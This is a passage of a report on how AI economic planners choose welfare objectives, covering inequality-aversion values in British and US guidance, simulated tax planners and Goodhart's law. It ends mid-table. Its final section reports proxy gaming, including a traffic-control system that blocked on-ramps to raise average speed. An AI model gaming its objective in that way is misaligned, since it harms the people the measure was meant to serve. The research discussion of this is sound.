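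The method can only compare small changes to an existing tax system. But a series of small changes can lead from any tax system to another, so judgements about small changes imply judgements about large ones. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, Sher (2021) proves that the implied judgements go in a circle unless the weights come from a sum of individual utilities, each of which may be transformed in its own way. If they don't, there are four tax systems, all raising the same revenue, such that the second is better than the first, the third is as good as the second, the fourth is better than the third, and the first is as good as the fourth.

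An AI planner that followed such weights could make a series of changes, each judged an improvement, and end up back where it started. Weights based on a fixed characteristic such as family background can avoid this, but weights based on the tax a person pays cannot. Sher concludes that addressing wider ethical concerns requires a deeper change to the theory than new weights.

It is also unclear who should set the weights. Saez and Stantcheva say the weights capture "society's concerns for fairness", but Manski objects that this seems to assume an outside authority, perhaps a moral philosopher, to assign them. He would instead count people's own views about fairness as part of their welfare. But this would also count prejudice, since some people want particular groups to have less.

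Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do, not as something to weigh against other people's gains. A planner can follow this approach, and avoid Sher's circles, by excluding every policy that violates a right and then maximizing a score among the rest. If taxing some people to help others violates their rights, as Nozick believed, this planner would reject policy C however poor the poorest household was. It would also reject policy A if the three poorest households lost income to a tax that benefits the richest, but not if they lost customers to a better competitor. The table of incomes is the same in both cases, so the planner would need to know how each policy produces its results.

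## How the strength of inequality aversion is chosen, and by whom

A government that wants to weight people's gains by income has to choose a value for inequality aversion (ε). British and American officials have recently used similar values, but the American one lasted little more than a year.

### The numbers that governments use

Britain's finance ministry tells civil servants how to compare spending proposals in a manual called the Green Book. In the current edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the welfare weight of a group is

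weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

after adjusting incomes for household size. A household on half the median has a weight of 2.46, and one on twice the median has a weight of 0.41. Analysts who use the weights must also show the unweighted result.

In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation for the president, adopted the same kind of formula with an exponent of 1.4, which gives a household on half the median a weight of 2.64. Agencies could choose whether to use the formula, which appeared in a revision of Circular A-4, the office's guidance on analysing regulations. The revision covered newly proposed rules from March 2024 and the remaining final rules from January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump ordered its withdrawal at the end of that January, and the office restored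 the 2003 version in February. In April its director also revoked the 2023 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

The 2003 circular asks agencies to describe distributional effects separately, so every dollar counts the same in the main calculation. Suppose a rule saves $1,000 a year for each of a million households with half the median income, and costs $2,000 a year for each of a million households with the median income. The rule passes with the 2023 weights, because its benefits are worth $2.64 billion and its costs $2 billion, but it fails under the 2003 circular. An AI policy adviser that followed federal guidance could have reversed its advice between January and March 2025 without any new evidence about the rule.

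Supporters of the weights argued that unweighted analysis hides losses to poor people. Equitable Growth (2023), a think tank, cited a 2019 proposal to restrict food assistance, in which billions of dollars in benefit cuts appeared only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government. Opponents wanted to keep the analysis as a test of efficiency. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi called the weights the most problematic part of the new circular. With an exponent of 1.4, preventing $1,000 of flood damage to a household on half the median income counts as much as preventing almost $7,000 of damage to one on twice the median. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) concludes that most of the nine official reviewers thought the changes to distributional analysis were ill-advised, though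 that is one author's reading of their comments.

The British figure may change too. The Treasury uses 1.3 to compare people but 1.0 to compare the present with a richer future. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommended 1.25 for both. Lowering the figure from 1.3 to 1.25 is enough to reverse the choice between policy A and doing nothing. On Atkinson's function, at 1.3 policy A is worth about $90 less per household than doing nothing, and at 1.25 it is worth about $85 more.

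The Green Book formula does not reproduce this result exactly, because it multiplies a household's whole gain by the weight at its starting income. This makes little difference for small changes, but the richest household gains $53,000 under policy A, and its weight should fall as its income rises. With fixed weights, policy A scores better than doing nothing even when inequality aversion is set at 1.3. A planner that searches for large reforms should therefore use the full welfare function instead of the Green Book formula.

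### Estimates from behaviour

HM Treasury describes its ε of 1.3 as an estimate of how fast the benefit of extra money falls as income rises. This makes the weights utilitarian rather than prioritarian. It also makes ε something researchers can try to measure.

One way to estimate ε is to study how people deal with risk. Suppose someone faces an even chance of an income of $20,000 or $80,000. If a guaranteed $40,000 would be just as good to her, her risk aversion is 1 on the scale used for ε. If she would settle for a guaranteed $32,000, it is 2. In a British study that Freeman and Groom review, Groom and David Maddison inferred a value of 2.19 from how much people insure their property and 1.58 from how national consumption responds to interest rates. Richard Layard and colleagues estimated ε more directly, by comparing the life satisfaction of British people on different incomes, and obtained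 1.32.

However, someone's risk aversion need not match the inequality aversion they want from their government. A person who insures everything she owns may still believe that the rich deserve their incomes, and someone who gambles with his own savings may object to a policy that puts a poor family's at risk. Insurance purchases also depend on how well people understand the contracts and whether they have cash to spare.

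Manski points out that in a large population, one person's choices barely affect the overall distribution of income. Someone who cares a great deal about equality will therefore often work, save and insure just as a selfish person would, but might choose very different policies if put in charge. In such cases, researchers cannot infer what people want for society from data on their private behaviour.

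### Surveys and the veil of ignorance

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about society. In *A 'Leaky Bucket' in the Real World*, Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo (2010) put two kinds of question to a representative sample of Finns. Answers to a version of Okun's leaky bucket question implied an ε below 0.5, while choices between societies with different income distributions implied an ε of around 3 or more. Perhaps the leaky bucket question made respondents think about waste, and the comparison of societies made them think about poverty.

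Other researchers place people behind a veil of ignorance, where they choose rules for a society without knowing their own position in it. In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (2005), Fredrik Carlsson, Dinky Daruvala and Olof Johansson-Stenman asked Swedish students to pick a society for an imaginary grandchild, who was equally likely to have any of the incomes in it. The median answer implied a value between 2 and 3. This could reflect just caution on the grandchild's behalf, so the researchers also asked questions in which the grandchild's income was certain and only other people's incomes varied. Many students would still give up some of the grandchild's income for a more equal society.

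| Method | Implied ε | Weight of a household on half the median |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky bucket (Finland) | below 0.5 | below 1.4 |
| Life satisfaction (Britain) | 1.32 | 2.5 |
| Saving and interest rates (Britain) | 1.58 | 3.0 |
| Insurance (Britain) | 2.19 | 4.6 |
| Imaginary grandchild (Sweden) | 2 to 3 | 4 to 8 |
| Choice between societies (Finland) | around 3 or more | around 8 or more |

Some people's views don't fit any ε. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes experiments in which small groups of students had to agree on a principle for determining their pay before they knew their places in the distribution. Most groups chose to maximize the average income subject to a guaranteed minimum, and almost none chose to maximize the lowest income. Atkinson's function cannot represent a fixed minimum.

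*Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), reports five studies with 2,508 participants. In one version, players gathered wood from fields with many or few trees and chose whether an AI assistant would raise the group's total harvest or help the players with the poorest fields. People who did not know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position. Their attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference, and they mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice.

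Experts disagree too. In a survey of economists that Freeman and Groom cite, the mean recommended value for comparing present and future consumption was 1.35 and the median was 1. Their own survey had a median of 1 overall and 1.4 among academic experts. They say they chose their own value of 1.25 deliberately and did not derive it from any single method. *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) similarly concludes that every method of setting welfare weights needs strong assumptions, so someone has to choose the weights by judgement. Hammitt adds that, at the same income, the weight is probably smaller for older people, partly because they have fewer years left to live.

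The evidence gives little support to an ε of zero, but the range of values that remains is wide enough to change which policy ranks first. Freeman and Groom warn that officials should not choose ε privately and then hide their judgement in a technical formula.

### Training a planner on votes

An AI system can also learn from votes, without anyone choosing ε. Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Groups of four played an investment game over several rounds. In some games every player received 10 coins each round, and in the others one player received 10 and the other three each received the same smaller amount. Players decided how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a redistribution rule then divided it among them.

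The researchers started with three rules that people had designed. Suppose the players receive 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The first puts in 5 and the others put in everything, so the fund starts with 17 coins and grows to 27.2.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Player with 10 coins | Each player with 4 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
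| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of their coins that players contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 coins back, so selfish players contribute nothing. The libertarian rule rewards contributions but preserves the initial inequality.

Koster and colleagues first recorded how people played and voted, and trained simulated players to imitate them. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a redistribution rule that would win as many of the simulated players' votes as possible against a rival rule. New groups of people then played under both the trained rule and a rival, and voted on which to use for another round.

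The AI's rule won about two thirds of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, about 60 percent against the libertarian one and slightly less than 60 percent against the liberal egalitarian one. It also beat human referees whom the researchers had trained to win votes. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it rewarded players for the share of their coins they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. It therefore reduced the initial inequality and punished free riders.

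This shows that a system can find a popular policy that its designers did not specify. But majority approval can neglect minorities, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. In most of their games, three players with few coins could outvote the one with many, but the minority can also be poor. If the five households in the earlier example vote for whichever policy gives them the most income, B beats doing nothing by three votes to one, beats C by three to two, and ties with A. A planner trained to win such votes would therefore favour B, even though B takes a fifth of the poorest household's income. A vote also doesn't show how much the voter has at stake.

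*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), a later paper by Koster and colleagues, trained a planner to maximize the players' total return instead of their votes. The players received resources from a shared pool and chose how much to give back. The planner shared resources more equally than the rival rules did and temporarily gave less to players who did not reciprocate. After studying its behaviour, the researchers wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to players, and this rule proved more popular.

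*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a planner can learn about inequality from votes. The researchers represent each voter's preferences as an arrow of fixed length in a space of possible features, so a voter likes an option more the further it lies in the direction of their arrow. They prove that, given enough voters, asking each one to compare a single pair of options is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, but those answers are not enough to find out how unequally that utility is spread.

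A society divided into two equal camps with exactly opposite preferences would split 50–50 on every question, and so would a society whose preferences point evenly in every direction. One answer per person therefore cannot distinguish them. Two related questions per person can, because the two answers are much more strongly correlated in the divided society. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per voter are enough to recover the entire distribution of preferences.

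Developers often train language models on single comparisons without recording who made them, and in this model such data cannot support an objective that responds to inequality. The result also depends on giving every voter's arrow the same length, which assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong, and votes alone cannot confirm this.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not specific to majority voting. Suppose a rule has to turn people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for society, whatever those individual rankings are. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

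- If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting fails because it can go round in a circle. Three households have these incomes, in thousands of dollars, under three tax plans:

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First household | 40 | 10 | 20 |
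| Second household | 29 | 30 | 10 |
| Third household | 20 | 21 | 22 |

If each household votes for its own income, Plan 2 beats Plan 1, Plan 3 beats Plan 2, and Plan 1 beats Plan 3, each by two votes to one. A planner that followed the majority would therefore keep switching plans indefinitely.

Yet Plan 1 is a good answer. Two households prefer Plan 2, but they gain only $1,000 each, while the first household loses $30,000. Plan 1 also has the highest income at the bottom, in the middle and at the top, so any social welfare function that treats households alike and rises with income ranks it first.

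This judgement uses more than rankings, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility disappears if we can compare different people's welfare. Maximin requires comparing only levels of welfare, to identify the worst-off person, while a utilitarian sum requires comparing the sizes of gains and losses. Manski quotes Arrow's 1951 remark that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's, though in 1978 Arrow accepted the utilitarian viewpoint for the purposes of an argument.

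A planner that uses incomes therefore avoids the theorem's conclusion only by assuming that equal incomes mean roughly equal welfare, which can be wrong for someone who is ill or disabled.

Another way to avoid cycles in majority voting is to have citizens vote only on the value of ε. If each citizen likes a value less the further it is from their own favourite, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and the median citizen's favourite wins, as Duncan Black showed in 1948. This would give ε a democratic basis, though few voters could say what difference a value of 0.8 rather than 1.3 would make to their lives.

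### Acting while people disagree

Suppose a legislature is evenly split between members who favour an ε of 0, 1 and 2. A planner could look for a compromise in several ways, using the equally distributed equivalent income (EDE) of each policy:

| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest average EDE across the three views | A |
| Highest average percentage gain in EDE over today | C |
| Smallest worst-case shortfall from each view's best policy | A |
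| Reject whatever any view ranks below doing nothing, then choose among the rest | C |

The result of averaging the three views depends on the units, even though averaging appears to treat the views equally. A wins by about $160 in dollars, but C wins easily in percentages, because the same number of dollars is a larger share of the lower EDE at a high ε. There is no neutral unit for comparing how much is at stake according to different moral views.

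The planner could instead look for a policy that does well under every view, but the table shows that this can also mean different things. Policy A limits the largest shortfall, but members with an ε of 2 think it is worse than doing nothing. Giving each view a veto avoids that outcome but favours the status quo. Members with an ε of 0 would block C if it wasted even one dollar of the money it transfers. Looking for a policy that does well under every view works best when the planner can find new options, such as policy A with the redistributive tax, which all three views rank first or tied for first.

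When no such option exists, the planner can return a menu to elected decision-makers. The Green Book already asks analysts to calculate switching values, the points at which a changed assumption would make an option no longer worthwhile. For ε, the switching value is about 0.75, where the best policy changes from A to C. This threshold is easier to think about in terms of Okun's bucket than as an exponent. A minister should choose C if she would accept losing more than about 40 percent of a small transfer to a household with half the giver's income.

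Whoever writes the menu still has power over the choice. If the menu lists A, B and C but leaves out A with the tax, the minister faces a harder choice than necessary. A planner that has searched millions of policies also needs a rule for shortening the list. It could remove only policies that another beats at every plausible ε, and report how many remain.

But ministers cannot study a menu for every minor road or regulation. For routine decisions, an elected government could set ε publicly and review it at fixed intervals, reserving menus for large choices such as tax reform. Developers should keep ε as a setting that officials can see and change. If they train a fixed ε into the planner, it may keep applying the ε chosen by a government that has since lost an election.

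## AI planners trained on different welfare objectives

Officials who can change a planner's objective need to know what the change will do. In a simulation, researchers can run the same economy under different objectives, which no government can do with a real one. In the best-known example, Zheng and colleagues trained a tax planner, the AI Economist, on two different measures of social welfare.

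### How the AI Economist works

The economy is a grid on which 4 or 10 simulated workers collect wood and stone. A worker can turn one unit of each into a house, which earns between 10 and 30 coins depending on the worker's building skill. Workers can also sell materials to each other. Moving, gathering, trading and building all take effort.

Each worker learns by trial and error to increase its own utility,

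u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η) − L

where C is the number of coins it holds, L is its total effort so far, and η sets how fast the benefit of extra coins falls. Nobody assigned the workers jobs. Those with little building skill learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

Each simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5 points. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner observes market prices and what each worker owns and has earned, but not how skilled they are.

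The workers and the planner both learn, which makes training unstable. A worker that has not yet learned to earn a living may respond to a tax by giving up work, which would distort what the planner learns about that tax. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes for 50 million steps. They then introduced taxes, raising the cap gradually and keeping the rates highly random at first so that the workers learned to respond to many different schedules. Training continued for another billion steps.

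The high-earning workers also learned to reduce their tax bills by shifting work between years so that more of their income fell into low-rate brackets.

### Gains over the standard formula

The main benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rate at each income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the average welfare weight of people above that income, relative to the population average. The term a is larger when many people earn about that income and few earn more. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly incomes respond when people keep more of each extra dollar. With G at 0.4 and a at 2, for example, the best rate is 55 percent if e is 0.25 and 23 percent if e is 1.

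Zheng and colleagues first tested their planner in a simpler economy with 100 workers, where the formula's assumptions hold. The planner arrived at almost the same tax rates as the formula, which suggests that the training method works. In the economy with gathering, trading and building, it scored higher than the Saez tax on both objectives:

| Objective | Gain with 4 workers | Gain with 10 workers |
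|---|---|---|
| "Utilitarian" | more than 8% | 2% |
| Equality times productivity | more than 12% | 8.6% |

The benchmark was strong because the researchers tried many values of e and kept the one that scored best. With four workers, the best value was about 3, whereas a standard statistical estimate from the simulated data gave 0.87. Much of the discrepancy arose because the workers traded with each other, so a tax on one worker could change another's income, which the Saez formula assumes does not happen. For example, when the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials. The two least skilled workers then earned less, although their own incomes were far below that bracket.

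The percentages in the first row are hard to interpret because utility has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every worker's utility would not change which taxes the planner prefers, but it would make the percentage gain smaller. The second objective is measured in coins, so its percentages do not have this problem.

### How the objective changed the taxes

With four workers, the two objectives led to similar taxes. The planner trained on the utilitarian objective set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low rates just below and above that range. In the American system, by contrast, rates rise steadily with income.

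With ten workers, tax rates on incomes between 9 and 160 coins followed different patterns under different objectives, and rates were lower overall when the planner maximized equality times productivity. Training noise is unlikely to explain all of these differences, since repeated runs with the same objective and map usually produced similar tax schedules.

Zheng and colleagues write that the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules. Rates may be lower under equality times productivity because this objective includes coins but not effort. If lower taxes lead people to work longer, it includes only the extra coins, while the utilitarian objective also subtracts the extra effort.

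The choice of objective also changed how the benchmark taxes ranked. The Saez tax always scored higher than a stylized version of the US federal income tax on the utilitarian objective, but the US tax often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

### Equality times productivity as a weighted sum

Multiplying equality by productivity looks like a balance between two goals, but it is the same as adding up incomes with fixed weights by rank. Zheng and colleagues define productivity as the workers' total coins and equality as

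equality = 1 − [n / (n − 1)] × Gini

where n is the number of people. Rank the people from poorest (i = 1) to richest (i = n), and let xᵢ be the income of the person at rank i. The Gini coefficient is then

Gini = Σ (2i − n − 1) × xᵢ / (n × total income)

Substituting this into the definition of equality and multiplying by total income gives

score = total income − Σ (2i − n − 1) × xᵢ / (n − 1) = [2 / (n − 1)] × Σ (n − i) × xᵢ

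For the five households in the earlier example, the weights (n − i) are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Today's score is half of 4 × 10 + 3 × 20 + 2 × 30 + 1 × 40, which is 100.

The richest household has a weight of zero. If its income doubles from 100 to 200, total income rises from 200 to 300 and equality falls from 0.50 to 0.33, so the score stays at exactly 100. The objective therefore fails the Pareto condition, though it meets the transfer principle. (Sen's measure, which uses the ordinary Gini coefficient, leaves the richest household a small positive weight.)

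Letting the richest worker prosper can still serve this objective, because that worker pays taxes and buys materials from the others. But the objective gives no weight to what the worker keeps.

In the simulation with four workers, the richest worker, who has zero weight, is a quarter of the population. In a country of millions, giving one person zero weight would hardly matter, but people just below the top would also have almost no weight. The richest 1 percent would average about half a percent of the poorest person's weight.

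### The "utilitarian" objective

The planner's other objective weights each worker's utility by the inverse of their income instead of equally. From poorest to richest, the five households receive 46, 23, 15, 11 and 5 percent of the total weight.

If the planner recalculates these weights whenever incomes change, its score can fall even when one household gains and nobody loses. Suppose that utility is the logarithm of income and that everyone works equally hard. Today's score is 2.893. If the richest household's income doubles to 200, its utility rises from 4.61 to 5.30, but its weight falls from 4.6 to 2.3 percent. The other households, which have lower utility, now make up more of the average, so the score falls to 2.869.

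This breaks the Pareto condition more seriously than equality times productivity does, because the score goes down instead of staying the same. It also rewards levelling down, since destroying half of the richest household's income without giving any to the others would raise the score to 2.908.

The general condition follows from the formula. With recalculated weights, the score is

S = Σ (uᵢ / xᵢ) / Σ (1 / xᵢ)

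Differentiating this shows that extra income for household k lowers the score if

uₖ − S > xₖ × u′(xₖ)

The left side is how far the household's utility exceeds the weighted average, which determines how much the score falls as the household's weight shrinks. The right side reflects the household's own gain. It always equals 1 for log utility and x^(1−η) for the utility function Zheng and colleagues use.

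Their article does not state the value of η. The results for three possible values, again with equal effort and incomes in thousands of dollars, are:

| η | Score if the richest has 100 | If it has 200 | If it has 300 | Income of the richest at which the score peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 2.893 | 2.869 | 2.857 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 6.98 | 6.92 | 6.87 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 13.42 | 13.47 | 13.42 | 163 |

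When η is 0.2, the score rises if the richest household's income doubles but falls back if it triples. For any positive η, further gains to the richest household lower the policy's score once that household's income is high enough.

All of this holds only if the planner recalculates the weights, which the article does not specify. It describes the weights as inverse pre-tax income in one place and as the inverse of the coins a worker holds in another. If the weights stayed fixed at their starting values, any gain would raise the score. At the starting incomes, the planner would then value an extra dollar as Atkinson's function does with an inequality aversion (ε) of 1 + η. But a poor household that later became rich would keep its original weight.

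The table below applies both objectives to the three policies, along with a plain average of log utility, which is closer to what most economists would call utilitarian:

| Objective | Today | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | 100 | 94 | 103 | 118 |
| Log utility with inverse-income weights | 2.89 | 2.77 | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| Log utility with equal weights | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.41 | 3.51 |

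All three measures rank policy C first. Without C, the top choice would be B under equality times productivity, doing nothing under the inverse-income weights, and A under the plain average.

### Language models as tax planners

Karten and colleagues, whose language-model planner revises a tax schedule through prompts, also divide each worker's utility by pre-tax income, but they do not scale the weights to add up to one. As a result, the total score can fall when everyone becomes richer. Suppose there are no taxes and every worker's pay doubles for the same hours. With log utility, raising a worker's income from $10,000 to $20,000 raises utility from 9.2 to 9.9, but the formula then divides it by an income twice as large. Leaving aside the cost of effort, the total score for the five households would fall by almost half.

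The simulation has 100 workers, with skills based on US Census data. In one version, each worker also has a persona written by a language model, such as a teacher who considers taxes a civic duty or an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. A language model judges whether the worker is satisfied with the tax policy, and a dissatisfied worker loses utility. The individual welfare index therefore includes political attitudes, and the planner can raise social welfare by pleasing people who dislike taxes, even if their incomes stay the same.

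In this version, the planner's schedule scored 93 percent higher than the US federal schedule, and a Saez schedule scored 114 percent higher than the federal one. The researchers had tuned the Saez schedule by making small changes to the planner's solution. The Saez schedule also scored higher than the planner's in a second test with three tax brackets and no personas. Neither comparison supports the claim in the paper's abstract that the planner improves on Saez solutions.

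Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a run with three workers, two kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25 percent less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and social welfare rose and fell with the quality of each winner's tax policy.

*TaxAgent* uses a language model both as the planner and as 50 households, over 120 simulated months. The researchers scored the results on equality times productivity, but did not tell the planner to maximize this. Its prompt lists incomes, wealth, past tax rates and recent figures for equality and productivity, and tells it to build the society "that you consider best", which leaves the choice of welfare objective to the model.

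On that measure, the planner did about as well as the Saez and US federal taxes for the first 40 months and better than both later. It tended to favour equality, but gave up some equality when productivity fell sharply. When GPT-4o was the planner, the score dropped slightly after month 100.

*TaxAgent* and the AI Economist use different formulas for what appears to be the same objective. The appendix to *TaxAgent* multiplies one minus the Gini coefficient by (n − 1)/n, whereas Zheng and colleagues multiply the Gini coefficient by n/(n − 1). As a result, the *TaxAgent* formula gives the richest of the 50 households a weight of 1 and the poorest a weight of 99. The difference between the formulas is small in a large population, but with five households the *TaxAgent* formula ranks policy A above doing nothing and the AI Economist formula does not, which is the same effect as the rescaling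 described at the start of the report. *TaxAgent* also measures wealth, so a household with a high income and no savings counts as poor.

### Welfare against GDP in a model fitted to American data

The economies described so far are largely invented. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, fitted theirs more closely to the United States. They trained simulated households to imitate the spending and working hours in a national survey, then adjusted the rest of the model until it roughly reproduced national statistics. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, proposed policies, tested them in the simulation, and chose one based on the results. The researchers compared its choices with those it made without access to the simulation.

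| Policy and objective | Change in the objective | Change in hours worked | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, to maximize GDP | +8.9% | +13.3% | +8.9% |
| Taxes, to maximize GDP, with an epidemic in 2020 | +10.3% | +15.3% | +10.3% |
| Taxes, to maximize welfare | +34.4% | −12.4% | −11.1% |
| Pensions, to build up the pension fund | +87.1% | −3.4% | −2.5% |

The planner that maximized GDP generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes than the one that maximized welfare, and people worked more. For the pension fund, the planner raised the average contribution rate from 9.4 to 17.5 percent. Each objective has its own comparison run, so the table does not give the exact difference in GDP between the GDP and welfare planners.

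The paper gives no formula for the "aggregate welfare" that rose by 34.4 percent, only one for the utility of one type of household, which adds up the benefits of consumption over time and subtracts a penalty for every hour worked. If aggregate welfare combines utilities of this kind, it could have risen while output fell for at least two reasons. People had more free time, and progressive taxes probably moved consumption to households that benefited more from it. The paper does not separate these effects, and an official might care a great deal which was larger. The 34.4 percent figure also has no clear meaning without a natural zero for utility, so it does not show that the gain in welfare was three times as large as the loss of output.

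### A set of climate policies in place of one answer

A planner can search for policies without first combining its objectives into one score. In *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) trained twelve simulated regions with two separate rewards. One is higher when global temperatures are lower, and the other is total world output. Every year from 2015 to 2300, each region decides how much to cut emissions and how much of its income to invest.

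The researchers repeated the training with 100 different pairs of weights on the two rewards. They then discarded every policy that another policy beat on one objective without doing worse on the other. This left 22 policies, ranging from the one that limits warming the most to the one that produces the most output.

A list like this shows how much progress on one goal a planner gives up for another. One policy led to the least warming, but only slightly less than another that produced substantially more output, so the researchers chose the second as their example of a climate policy. A planner with a single objective would have returned one of these policies without showing how close the other was.

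Biswas and colleagues also measured how unequally emissions were spread across the regions. A policy that compromised between the climate and output goals had the lowest inequality on average. RICE50+, a standard model with one objective, produced a Gini coefficient for emissions of around 0.5 by 2100. But the researchers did not train the regions to reduce inequality, so the search might have missed fairer policies. Equal emissions also don't imply equal living standards, and a poor region may need to emit more as it grows.

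The 22 policies still depend on value judgements. World output counts every dollar equally, whether it goes to Europe or to Africa, so a policy that gives up some output to help poor regions may never make the list. The method also adds the two rewards with fixed weights, so it can miss a compromise that is not the best under any pair of weights. The regions all share the same rewards, whereas real governments put their own countries first. A negotiator can choose among the listed trade-offs, but would need a new search to consider a goal the researchers left out.

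### From simulated economies to real ones

These experiments are useful for comparing objectives because researchers can keep everything else the same. When the AI Economist sets different taxes under different objectives in the same ten-worker economy, politics and history cannot explain the difference. Multiplying equality by productivity gives the richest person zero weight in any economy, simulated or real, because this result follows from the algebra alone.

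Predictions about what a tax would do are much less reliable, because they depend on how the simulated people behave. For example, the AI Economist and *TaxAgent* produced opposite productivity results for an economy with no taxes. In the AI Economist, this economy always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality, because workers kept everything they earned and so worked more. In *TaxAgent*, it had the lowest productivity and high unemployment. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since *TaxAgent* measures productivity as average wealth. But a finance ministry would still reach opposite conclusions about whether taxes and redistribution make a country poorer, depending on which simulation it used.

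Fitting a model to real data helps, but good forecasts do not guarantee good policy advice. Mi and colleagues' model came within 0.8 percent of actual American output, consumption and capital in its one-year forecasts for 2024. It was much worse at predicting how individual households change their working hours. Its typical error was only 6 percent smaller than if it had predicted the average change for every household. This weakness matters because the model's tax policies affected GDP mainly through working hours. The data also show how hours changed along with incomes and other circumstances, not how people respond to a new tax.

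Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for real-world use. Their simulation has few workers and leaves out many of the choices people face. They warn that someone could use a more realistic version to increase inequality and present the result as an AI system's finding. They also warn that a simulation that leaves out some communities could produce biased taxes.

Faster simulations make it easier to check how much a result depends on such assumptions. *EconoJax* (2024), a rebuilt version of the AI Economist, can train 100 workers in 15 minutes, while earlier work took several days. Researchers could therefore train planners on many objectives, each under several assumptions about how people respond to taxes. If the recommended top tax rate changed mostly with the objective, the choice of rate would depend mainly on values. If it changed mostly with the assumptions, better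 evidence about real taxpayers would be more useful than further debate about the objective.

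## How optimization exploits what a measure leaves out

The planners in those simulations learned to raise their scores. Whether people would benefit depends on how closely the score matches what matters to them, and that match can get worse once a planner starts to maximize it.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from simulated traffic, where an AI system controls a few of the cars. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so average speed looks like a sensible proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. But the system learned to block the on-ramps. Average speed rose because traffic already on the highway moved freely, while the cars on the ramps stood still. On the researchers' measure of total commuting time, the result was about 25 times worse than ordinary driving.

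### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces that version to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms:

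- Regressional: the policy with the highest score is often one whose score was too generous. If a planner compares forecasts for a million tax reforms, the winner probably owes part of its lead to forecasting error.
- Extremal: the measure follows the goal only in the ordinary range. Average income is a fair guide to living standards under most policies, but not under the earlier one that gave a single household everything.
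- Causal: the planner changes the measure without changing the goal. Households with bank accounts tend to be better off, but opening an empty account for every poor household would not make them richer.
- Adversarial: other people respond to the measure in their own interest. French colonial officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, as *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts. The simulated workers who moved income between tax years were also exploiting a rule.

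The damage depends on how far the measure can differ from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that over-optimizing a measure can be useless or harmful, and that harm is more likely when very large errors in the measure are not rare.

### How a partial objective can leave people worse off

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. In the model, people value several attributes of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point, increasing one means reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

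Their example is a system that recommends online content, but the same formulas can describe an economy. Suppose welfare is the sum of output, jobs, health and free time, each on a scale that starts at zero. Each uses resources equal to the square of its value, and total resource use cannot exceed 100. The planner's objective includes only output and jobs.

| | Output | Jobs | Health | Free time | Planner's score | Welfare |
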